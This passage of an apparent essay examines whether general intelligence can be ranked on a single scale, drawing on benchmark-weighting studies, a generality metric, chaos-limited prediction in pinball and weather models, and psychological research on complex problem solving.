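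Their third premise is that ability in one area is only weakly correlated with ability in others, so a single number loses a lot of information. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because if agents that do well in simple settings also do well in complex ones, cases like A and B are rare and most sets of weights give much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the specialised abilities of animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that people have several distinct intelligences. For humans, though, the premise is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations between mental tests that gave rise to *g*. They reply that IQ scores may correlate with broader abilities in people without doing so in machines, and they note that language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests. That is a good reason not to assume that human correlations hold for AI,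 but whether AI systems' own scores correlate is an empirical question.

Finally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is one thing. Seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers, following speech and responding to emotional cues all take intelligence. They see no reason to think that these abilities belong in a single natural category with solving verbal puzzles, and leaving them out would exclude much of what human minds do. They conclude that any combined score is an artificial composite. This seems right, but artificial composites can still be useful, so the argument counts only against a claim to have found the one true scale.

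They also object to using humans as the standard, partly because people keep moving it. For example, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence (AGI) if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

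Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They use this finding to answer critics who treat such errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. They add that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. They therefore think that one bizarre failure or one brilliant result tells us little about a system's overall ability. This follows for general ability, but a hospital that wants to use the classifier still has to care about the bizarre failures.

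The argument weakens the idea of superintelligence less than it weakens the ladder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so ranking one above people would not require agreed weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, because humans will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from machines. But that is a prediction about what engineers will build, and the arbitrariness of the weights does not support it.

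### How general people are

Most discussions of AGI treat human beings as the example of a general intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questions this in a LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He argues that people solve many problems only when the problems come in a form that suits human learning. They would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen program does, so they would probably score very low on a scale like Legg and Hutter's. He calls *g* a misnomer because it shows that people's abilities are correlated, not that people are good at everything.

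He also suggests that generality might take a lot of effort to build. In his model, an agent has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the strongest, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. Joining two specialists may not help. If a social specialist and a spatial one interfere with each other, so that together they reach only (21, 21, 5), the combined agent has a power of 2,205, less than the social specialist alone. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show that such a world is possible.

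Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the same forum, objected in the comments that no agent with limited computing power can predict random programs, so failing that test doesn't distinguish humans from any other agent. He also asked how humans could have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced creatures built for those jobs. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and that people progressed as far as they did by building on earlier generations' work. His answer explains human success without perfect generality, but he also concedes by it that a modest amount of general ability is very useful.

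Part of Armstrong's evidence, now out of date, was that AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are sceptical of the scale, describe chatbots as more general than the classic narrow systems.

The same dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" at an earlier event in Paris, according to the transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

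Hassabis mainly argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general", which does not require them to be able to solve every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues later set out LeCun's side of the argument in a paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* (2026) reports their claim that even under ideal conditions the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

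This is largely a disagreement about weights. Counting the fraction of all possible problems that a brain can solve gives every problem the same weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern anyone could use. That fraction is close to zero for both a person and a mouse, so it is a poor way to compare them. Hassabis implicitly gives more weight to problems that arise in the world, but he doesn't list them or say how much each one counts.

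Measuring adaptability instead of generality still requires choosing weights. LeCun holds that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training. To call a system superhuman at this, a tester has to decide which new problems to set, since one agent might adapt faster to new games and another to new colleagues.

### Some methods are plainly more general than others

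Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think general intelligence is a meaningful concept even though nobody has a mature theory of it. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that humans fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in machines humans designed, although our ancestors faced no engineering problem much harder than making a spear. This is a fair answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's remark about the deep sea, because an agent that can build a submarine is not confined to the environment its body suits.

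Yudkowsky and Soares also compare Deep Blue, which could play chess but not even draughts, with a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. The variant broke previous records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. It does better than Deep Blue on all of these games, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. However, this result applies to the learning algorithm, which had to be trained separately on each game. A network trained only on Go is as narrow as Deep Blue.

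Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is less clear-cut. Alice memorises the few routes she needs in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth is better everywhere else. Most people would call Beth's knowledge more general, because she can make far more journeys. But Beth doesn't dominate Alice, and if Alice only ever drives to work and to the shops, weights based on her actual driving would put her first. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest asking how much an agent learns instead of how much it knows, but admit that they can't quantify challenges and environments in a way that would make this a formal definition.

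### Measuring generality separately from capability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021) propose a formal measure that organises tasks by difficulty. They argue that "general intelligence" mixes up two things. Capability is how far up the scale of difficulty an agent can get. Generality is how consistently it solves the tasks below that level.

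Let ψ(*h*) be an agent's average performance, between 0 and 1, on tasks of difficulty *h*. Its capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

M = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*.

The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The spread grows as an agent swaps success on easy tasks for success on hard ones. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality from −1 to 1. Three invented agents on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10 show how it works:

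| What the agent solves | Capability | M | Spread | Normalised generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything from 0 to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing below 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | −1 |

All three are equally capable, and an ordinary average over the scale would not distinguish them. If two agents have maximum generality, the more capable one solves every task the other solves, so ranking them doesn't require weighting the tasks.

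This measure applies to an individual, whereas *g* describes a population. In one test, 496 people each tried 23 mazes in which they had to collect as many dots as possible. No factor explained more than about 12% of the variance in their results, so no general factor dominated, yet some individuals were very general. About 13% had negative scores, meaning they failed more on the easier mazes. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued or completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern.

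These are some of the results:

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes | People | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | People and programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | Rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Primate cognition tests | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

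In most of the tests, generality and capability were only weakly related. The correlation was high for images, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this may come from the design of the test. They found that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in the small artificial environments where people did no better than a Q-learning program, the programs were more general than people of similar capability.

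The measure doesn't get rid of arbitrary choices, because somebody has to put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how much the choice of scale can matter, using 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species. They first called a flower difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On that scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. When they instead measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most capable program was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine.

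Difficulty is even harder to compare across the four kinds of environment. Suppose that simple, complicated, complex and chaotic settings each take up one unit of a scale from 0 to 4, in that order. Agent A's generality is then 1.02 and B's is 0.73, even though A does so poorly in complex settings, because failure counts less against an agent on tasks rated as hard. If complex settings come before complicated ones, A's generality falls to 0.68 while B's stays at 0.73, making B the more general. It isn't obvious which order is right, since haggling at a street stall is complex and repairing a jet engine is complicated, but many more people can haggle. The tester's scale of difficulty can therefore affect which agent scores higher, much as the choice of weights can in an average.

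### More varied tests give less stable rankings

Researchers can also measure how much a ranking depends on weights in AI benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others use only the order in which each task ranks the models, and for these Zhang and Hardt adapt the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

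Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable. No single task should dictate the result. A model that beats another on every task should rank above it. The order of two models should depend only on how those two compare on each task. The method should also work for any set of rankings the tasks produce.

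Popular benchmarks of this kind rank models by how often they beat the others, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Three models rank in the order 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on another three, and 3, 1, 2 on the last two. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. If a fourth model joins that always loses to model 2 but beats model 1 on three tasks, model 2 gets nine more wins and model 1 gets six. Although models 1 and 2 still perform the same relative to each other on every task, model 2 now leads by 19 to 16. (The paper prints 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

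The theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven of these by experiment. They asked how far the ranking could move if someone replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This normally leaves the order of models within a task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between their scores. If half the answers in a task are random, the gaps halve and so does the task's influence on the average, which in effect changes the weights. Randomizing half the answers in everything except the complex settings would put B ahead of A, just as doubling the weight on complex settings did.

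For each benchmark, one study searched for the mixture of random answers that changed the ranking of models most. It compared the size of that change with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and 1 if their rankings are unrelated. The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs of models that changed order. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and at worst 12% of pairs changed order. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and up to 54% of pairs could change order.

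These are extreme worst cases, because the search could destroy up to 99% of the correct answers in some tasks. But OpenLLM was unstable under much milder changes. When at least half the answers in every task stayed intact, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, the search still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model about 45 places in a list of the top 100 of several thousand models. Including only the top 100 probably exaggerates the effect, since models with similar averages are easy to reorder.

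Zhang and Hardt found a weaker version of the same pattern in eleven benchmarks that combine rankings. They took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would reorder them if added. In over half of the benchmarks, some leading model could move at least half the length of the list.

Zhang and Hardt observed this trade-off but did not prove that it must hold. A model that won every task would still have a stable first place on a very diverse benchmark. But the trade-off is awkward for anyone measuring general intelligence, because the natural way to make a test more general is to add tasks unlike those it already has. If the new tasks rank the models differently, the overall order depends more on the weights.

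### Weights chosen for a purpose

Many useful measures depend on weights that people chose. A consumer price index weights the prices of bread, rent and bus fares by how much households spend on each. A pensioner and a student buy different things, so the index fits neither of them exactly. It is still informative because its weights are chosen for a definite purpose, which is to measure what a typical household pays.

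A tester can choose weights for agents in the same way. Suppose an insurance office finds that its work is 40% simple, 40% complicated, 15% complex and 5% chaotic. With those weights, A would score 0.77 and B would score 0.655. For a relief agency whose work is 10% simple, 20% complicated, 50% complex and 20% chaotic, A would score 0.44 and B would score 0.52. Neither set of weights is arbitrary, because each describes a real job.

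Basing the weights on a particular job gives up the claim to measure general intelligence as such. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept both indexes, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But the weights are arbitrary again when a developer claims that one system is more generally intelligent than another without saying for what, because there is then no job to base them on. If the developer publishes the four separate scores, the insurance office and the relief agency can at least work out their own rankings.

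## How unpredictability limits what a score can show

The invented agents A, B and C all scored 0.1 in chaotic settings, so those settings never affected which agent ranked first, however heavily they were weighted. Real tasks can also fail to separate agents. If even the best possible agent would do badly at a task, all agents get low, nearly equal scores, and agreeing on the weights doesn't help. This often happens because nobody can predict the outcome. Mathematical chaos is the best-understood case, because one can estimate how far ahead any forecaster could predict.

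### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after a time *t* it is about

δ(*t*) = δ₀ · e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The formula is an average, and it works only while the error is small, because a forecast can't miss by more than the system's full range. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is useful until δ(*t*) reaches Δ. Solving for that time gives the forecast horizon:

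*T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast horizon only a little. Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that the starting error is a hundredth of what the forecaster can tolerate. Her horizon is then about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20, however much harder it was to achieve.

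The logistic map with α at 4 is much harder to forecast, because errors double on average at every step. A starting number rounded to three decimals can be off by 0.0005, and ten doublings turn that into about 0.5, half of the map's range. So no agent can do much better than guess when forecasting the map twenty steps ahead from rounded numbers.

### Tasks with a low ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, applies this mathematics to the limits of intelligence. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily great reasoning power, memory and speed that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that the intellect the mathematician Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and position in nature and to which nothing was uncertain, would need perfect measurements. Every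 instrument has finite precision, calculations have rounding errors, and at very small scales heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that nobody can remove. Chaos then amplifies these errors and uncertainties.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that no mind could be very good at them. It compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so there is no room to improve. In chess, computers have shown that people were far from the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

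Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified game of pinball in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. Two paths that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart, hit its curved surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and bouncing doubles this difference. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as far apart as before. After *N* bounces, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 5^*N*. A gap that starts at the width of an atom grows to at least 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, so one path can hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely.

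When a launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after three or four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, keeps the path predictable for only about nine more bounces.

Whether such a task separates two agents depends on how far ahead they must predict. Suppose one agent's camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and another's to within a thousandth. Both agents can predict roughly where the ball will be after two bounces, only the one with the better camera can after five, and both are guessing after twenty. They would score equally on a test about the second or twentieth bounce, but the one with the better camera would score far higher on a test about the fifth. Its lead would come from the camera, which is hardly evidence of greater intelligence.

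In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters not to waste time on questions that a rule of thumb can answer, or on questions where sophisticated models do no better than chance. Effort helps most on the questions in between, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A tester who wants to separate agents should also look for questions in this zone, but which questions fall in it depends on the agent.

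### When a higher score is luck

Many hard prediction tasks allow only a small advantage over guessing, which is hard to detect. Suppose one agent correctly predicts whether a share price will rise or fall 51% of the time, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves each score by about 5 percentage points, so the guesser gets the higher score in about 42% of tests.

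Luck typically shifts a score on a test of *n* questions by about 50/√*n* percentage points (one standard deviation), or half a point when there are 10,000 questions. If a tester sets the pass mark at 51% on a test of that length, a guesser will pass only about 2% of the time, but an agent whose true accuracy is 51% will pass only half of the time. For that agent to pass four times out of five, with the same risk of passing a guesser, the test needs about 20,000 questions, which would take 55 years at one question a day. Comparing two agents whose scores both depend on luck takes about 40,000 questions each, if their luck is independent. The number of questions required is inversely proportional to the square of the agent's advantage over guessing, so an agent that is right 60% of the time needs only about 200 questions to show that it isn't guessing.

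Testing many agents makes this worse. If 100 agents each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically get about 62 right. On a leaderboard, that agent would look clearly better than the rest.

A low ceiling on accuracy makes the difference between two agents too small for a test of reasonable length to detect, but that difference can still be important. For example, someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 even £1 bets makes £200 on average.

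### Doing well without predicting

Heninger argues that an agent who can't predict events can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Several readers of the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected this inference. One pointed out that the proof concerns an idealised board with no player. He argued that the conclusion about skill would be the same if the limit on prediction were 13 bounces or 120, so the number can't support that conclusion. A reviewer there quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

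Heninger himself explains that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it carefully up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so it seldom gets among the disks. The critics see this as ordinary control. One gives an extreme case in which an agent can choose between entering a completely unpredictable environment and getting the maximum reward. The best agent always takes the reward and never learns anything about the unpredictable environment.

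An agent can also use fast control in place of accurate prediction. In Heninger's example, the error grows fivefold per bounce. If a player could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would never exceed about half a millimetre. The player could keep the ball on course indefinitely with an instrument a million times coarser than the one needed to predict twelve bounces. The same critic mentions fusion reactors, where fast but fairly unintelligent control systems contain a plasma that would otherwise escape in milliseconds. But control requires a way to act on the system, and the rules of pinball don't let the player touch the ball among the disks.

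An agent that can neither control a chaotic system nor avoid it can still learn how often different outcomes occur. The twentieth number from the logistic map is unpredictable, but over a long run about a fifth of the numbers are below 0.1 and only about 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent that knows this can make sensible bets. Heninger and Johnson accept this but note that in some chaotic systems the frequencies themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Predicting frequencies also has a ceiling, because two agents that know an event happens a fifth of the time, but can't tell when, will make the same forecasts.

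Two agents that make the same forecasts may still act differently on them. For example, two farmers may both know that half of all years are wet and half are dry. One plants only a crop that yields 10 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. The other plants half her land with that crop and half with a crop that yields 10 sacks in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, so she gets 5 sacks every year. A test that scored forecasts or average yield would rank the two farmers equally. But if a family needs 4 sacks to get through the winter, only the second farmer's family survives a dry year. To measure this kind of skill, a test has to score survival.

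These skills may not all be the same ability that other tests measure. Avoiding the dangerous part of the board looks like ordinary planning, since the player has to work out which shots are predictable. Learning frequencies resembles the pattern-finding in many intelligence tests. But a fast controller can do very well without being intelligent in any usual sense. One critic's example is a pendulum that stays upright because its pivot vibrates very fast, with nothing sensing or computing. An agent's high score in an unpredictable environment may therefore reflect its reaction time or the strength of its motors. Legg and Hutter's measure would count all of these, because it scores reward however the agent earns it. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents that are good at one are also good at the others.

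### A test case: the weather

Heninger and Johnson use the weather as a real-world example of chaos. They say that simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages predict better. Since then, researchers have also been able to examine that limit with AI models that learn from about forty years of past weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* that such models outperform the leading physics-based ones at forecasts of up to ten days.

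Vonich and Hakim (2025) make the largest claim for longer forecasts in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran a forecast for a date in 2020 with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and compared it with what happened. They then calculated how to change the starting weather to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times over longer and longer periods. For 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of these, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. The forecasts then stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal.

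This uses the outcome to choose the starting point, so it is not a forecast in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that good enough starting conditions exist. The 27.5 days also fall entirely within the 32 days to which they fitted the model. When they fitted only 14 days, the forecasts stayed better than unadjusted ones until about day 30. A forecast that is nearly right on day 14 resembles a new forecast that starts then, which makes this result less surprising.

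The adjustments may have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as correcting errors in the measured weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting weather unchanged. The error fell by a similar amount, as it did with various mixtures of the two adjustments. A good fit in hindsight therefore can't show how much of the original error came from the measurements. They then accepted a change to the starting weather only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the accepted changes are closer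 to real corrections.

It is also unclear whether AI models reproduce the way errors grow in the real atmosphere. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger ones. Many meteorologists think that this sets a hard limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. If the first thousandfold improvement in measurement extended forecasts by 20 days, the next by 10, the next by 5 and so on, the total extension would never reach 40 days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, although popular accounts use the name for any chaos.

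Chen and colleagues ran or obtained 50 forecasts from each of four recent AI models, all starting from the same day in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should. They concluded that the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but the evidence is clear for only one. At scales of around 400 km, three of the models started with differences between forecasts as large as those in the physics-based system, so there was no room for fast growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with much smaller differences, which should have grown quickly but did not.

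In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that errors grow more slowly in AI weather models because the training data leave out most small, fast processes, so the models learn a smoother atmosphere. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. One trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

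Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, error growth looked more like that in a physics-based model, but the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of the drop may occur because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and can add a new error each time. They acknowledge that this version generates more small-scale variation than is physically possible. They also trained models to run backwards, which a physics simulation can't do for long because small errors grow too fast. One of these models predicted past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days. A high forecast score is what somebody planning a harvest needs, but these results make it weak evidence that a model has learned how the atmosphere works.

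A limit of ten days is about right for single forecasts that start from the best estimate of the day's weather, since Pangu-Weather reaches 9.3 days, but it is too low for weather prediction in general. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work in which averages over many forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large patterns less than the standard theory assumes, and that the atmosphere is predictable for a month or more. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results suggest caution, because GraphCast may lack the processes that would spoil a forecast that long. If every agent does equally badly at three weeks, a tester can't yet tell whether they have reached the limit of predictability or share the same weakness.

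### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman extend the argument from weather to business and politics. They argue that a clever forecaster predicts near-term events much better than a simple rule does, but that this advantage shrinks as uncertainty grows, until both do equally badly. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because an engineer's design can be judged on its merits now, while a company's strategy takes years to evaluate. They don't claim that companies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

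Their evidence comes from the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to men at enlistment, as compiled by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
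| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders don't score that high, but neither do doctors, so by this standard cognitive skill isn't the key to medicine either. The heads of large firms score almost as high as lawyers and well above the heads of small firms, although running a large firm presumably involves longer plans and more people. The table also shows who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps them do it, and medical schools select for good grades while voters do not.

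AI Impacts thinks the argument points to something interesting but needs changes. How far ahead an agent can usefully plan depends on how chaotic the system is as well as on the number of years. At long horizons, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, though the best possible performance may still take as much skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find. If chief executives also need charisma, and firms sometimes have to trade intelligence against it, that would also explain the Swedish scores. AI Impacts therefore expects a superintelligence to have a smaller advantage than people might think, but one well above zero, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with it.

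Another difficulty is that long-term results don't always depend on long-term forecasts. Suppose two firms start at the same size, but one makes slightly better decisions and so grows 1% more than the other each month. After ten years it is 3.3 times as large, even though nobody at either firm looked more than a month ahead.

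## Whether IQ predicts success in simulated complex systems

Psychologists study how much intelligence helps a mayor or a chief executive, which the Swedish scores can't show, by having many people run the same simulated town or company and comparing their results with their intelligence test scores. German researchers began these experiments in the 1970s and named the subject complex problem solving. The experiments are the most direct test in people of whether skill at puzzles that can be solved by analysis carries over to systems that change as a person acts on them.

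### The town of Lohhausen

In a yearbook report for 1982–83, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner remarked that most people who write to newspapers about complex political problems think they could do much better if given the chance. His group therefore gave people that chance in computer simulations. Participants governed a developing country, ran factories and, in a study that Dörner and three colleagues published in 1983, served as mayor of the fictional small town of Lohhausen.

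The town had more than 2,000 variables, and the simulation compressed ten years into ten hours. The mayors were students with no special knowledge of the job. Part of the study compared ways of training them, but the study became famous for the low correlations it found between IQ and success. According to Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, the ability to stay calm and to switch easily between analytic and more holistic thinking predicted success instead.

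Dörner argued that intelligence tests leave out most of what makes real problems hard. A test question contains all the information a person needs, has a clear goal and stays the same while the person thinks. In a complex problem, many variables affect one another and some of them are hidden. The situation changes even if the person does nothing, and there are several vague goals that may conflict. Dörner proposed that such problems require a separate ability, which he called operative intelligence. If he was right, an IQ score measures skill at well-defined problems but not the ability people need for complex ones.

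Dörner and Funke also describe an "emergency reaction" in which people dealing with complex systems act faster, take more risks, break more rules and test their ideas less. A test of low-pressure puzzles could easily miss this weakness. But some of the calm in Lohhausen may have resulted from success, since it is easier to stay calm when the town is doing well.

### A shirt factory and a handball team

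Many later studies used smaller simulations. The most common is probably Tailorshop, a shirt factory with 24 variables, according to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*. *When Less Is Less* (Funke, Fischer and Holt, 2017) describes a usual session. Participants buy machines and materials, hire workers, set the shirt price and decide how much to spend on advertising. They then run the factory for a simulated month and look at the results. After six months of practice, they start again and have twelve months to make the company as valuable as they can. Most decisions have several effects. For example, higher wages motivate the workers to make more shirts, but the company has to pay those wages whether or not the shirts sell.

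Samuel Greiff and Joachim Funke proposed a much smaller kind of simulation, MicroDYN, in 2009. A test usually contains about ten systems, and Heidelberg University's *MicroDYN Approach* gives the participant three to five minutes to explore each. In one, he coaches a handball team by setting the amounts of three kinds of training, A, B and C, and sees how they affect results such as the power of the players' throws. He draws arrows to show what affects what, then has four rounds to bring the results to given targets.

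In an invented example, each unit of training A raises power of throw by 2 points and lowers motivation by 1, each unit of B raises motivation by 3, and C does nothing. A participant who tries one unit of each alone will discover these effects in three rounds. To raise power by 8 and motivation by 5, he needs four units of A and three of B in total. If a result also changes by itself, he can find out by setting all the training to zero for a round.

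Psychologists call this strategy "vary one thing at a time". Funke and colleagues point out that it solves nearly every MicroDYN task, because the systems are simple and contain nothing random. In one study they cite, participants' use of the strategy correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with how much they learned about the systems, after allowing for measurement error.

### Why early studies found so little

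Funke, an early critic of Dörner's conclusion, asked in the title of his 1983 article whether test intelligence was a predictor after all. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) gives several reasons why a real link could have gone unnoticed.

Early studies usually had each person run a simulation only once, so luck affected the scores. In 1990, Süß had 137 Berlin pupils run Tailorshop twice, with different starting conditions, and their two results correlated at 0.67. With a score of that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 with IQ would appear as about 0.41, which is noticeably lower but still most of the link. Süß had already corrected faults in the scoring, so older versions may have been less reliable.

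Vague goals also make performance hard to score. One mayor may try to fill the treasury while another spends the money on housing. Both may achieve what they wanted, but a score based on the town's finances will make only the first look competent.

Testing only students can also hide a link between IQ and success in simulated systems, because students' IQs vary less than those of the whole population. If the correlation in the population were 0.43 and students' IQs varied half as much, the correlation among students would be about 0.23.

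Finally, a broad intelligence test includes tasks such as remembering lists, which may be of little use in running a factory. The Berlin pupils' success correlated at 0.34 with their reasoning scores but only at 0.22 with their overall scores. In a second study, 152 university students ran a simulated forestry company, and the two correlations were 0.34 and 0.33. The overall score in that study came only from reasoning and speed tasks, so it was much closer to a pure reasoning score.

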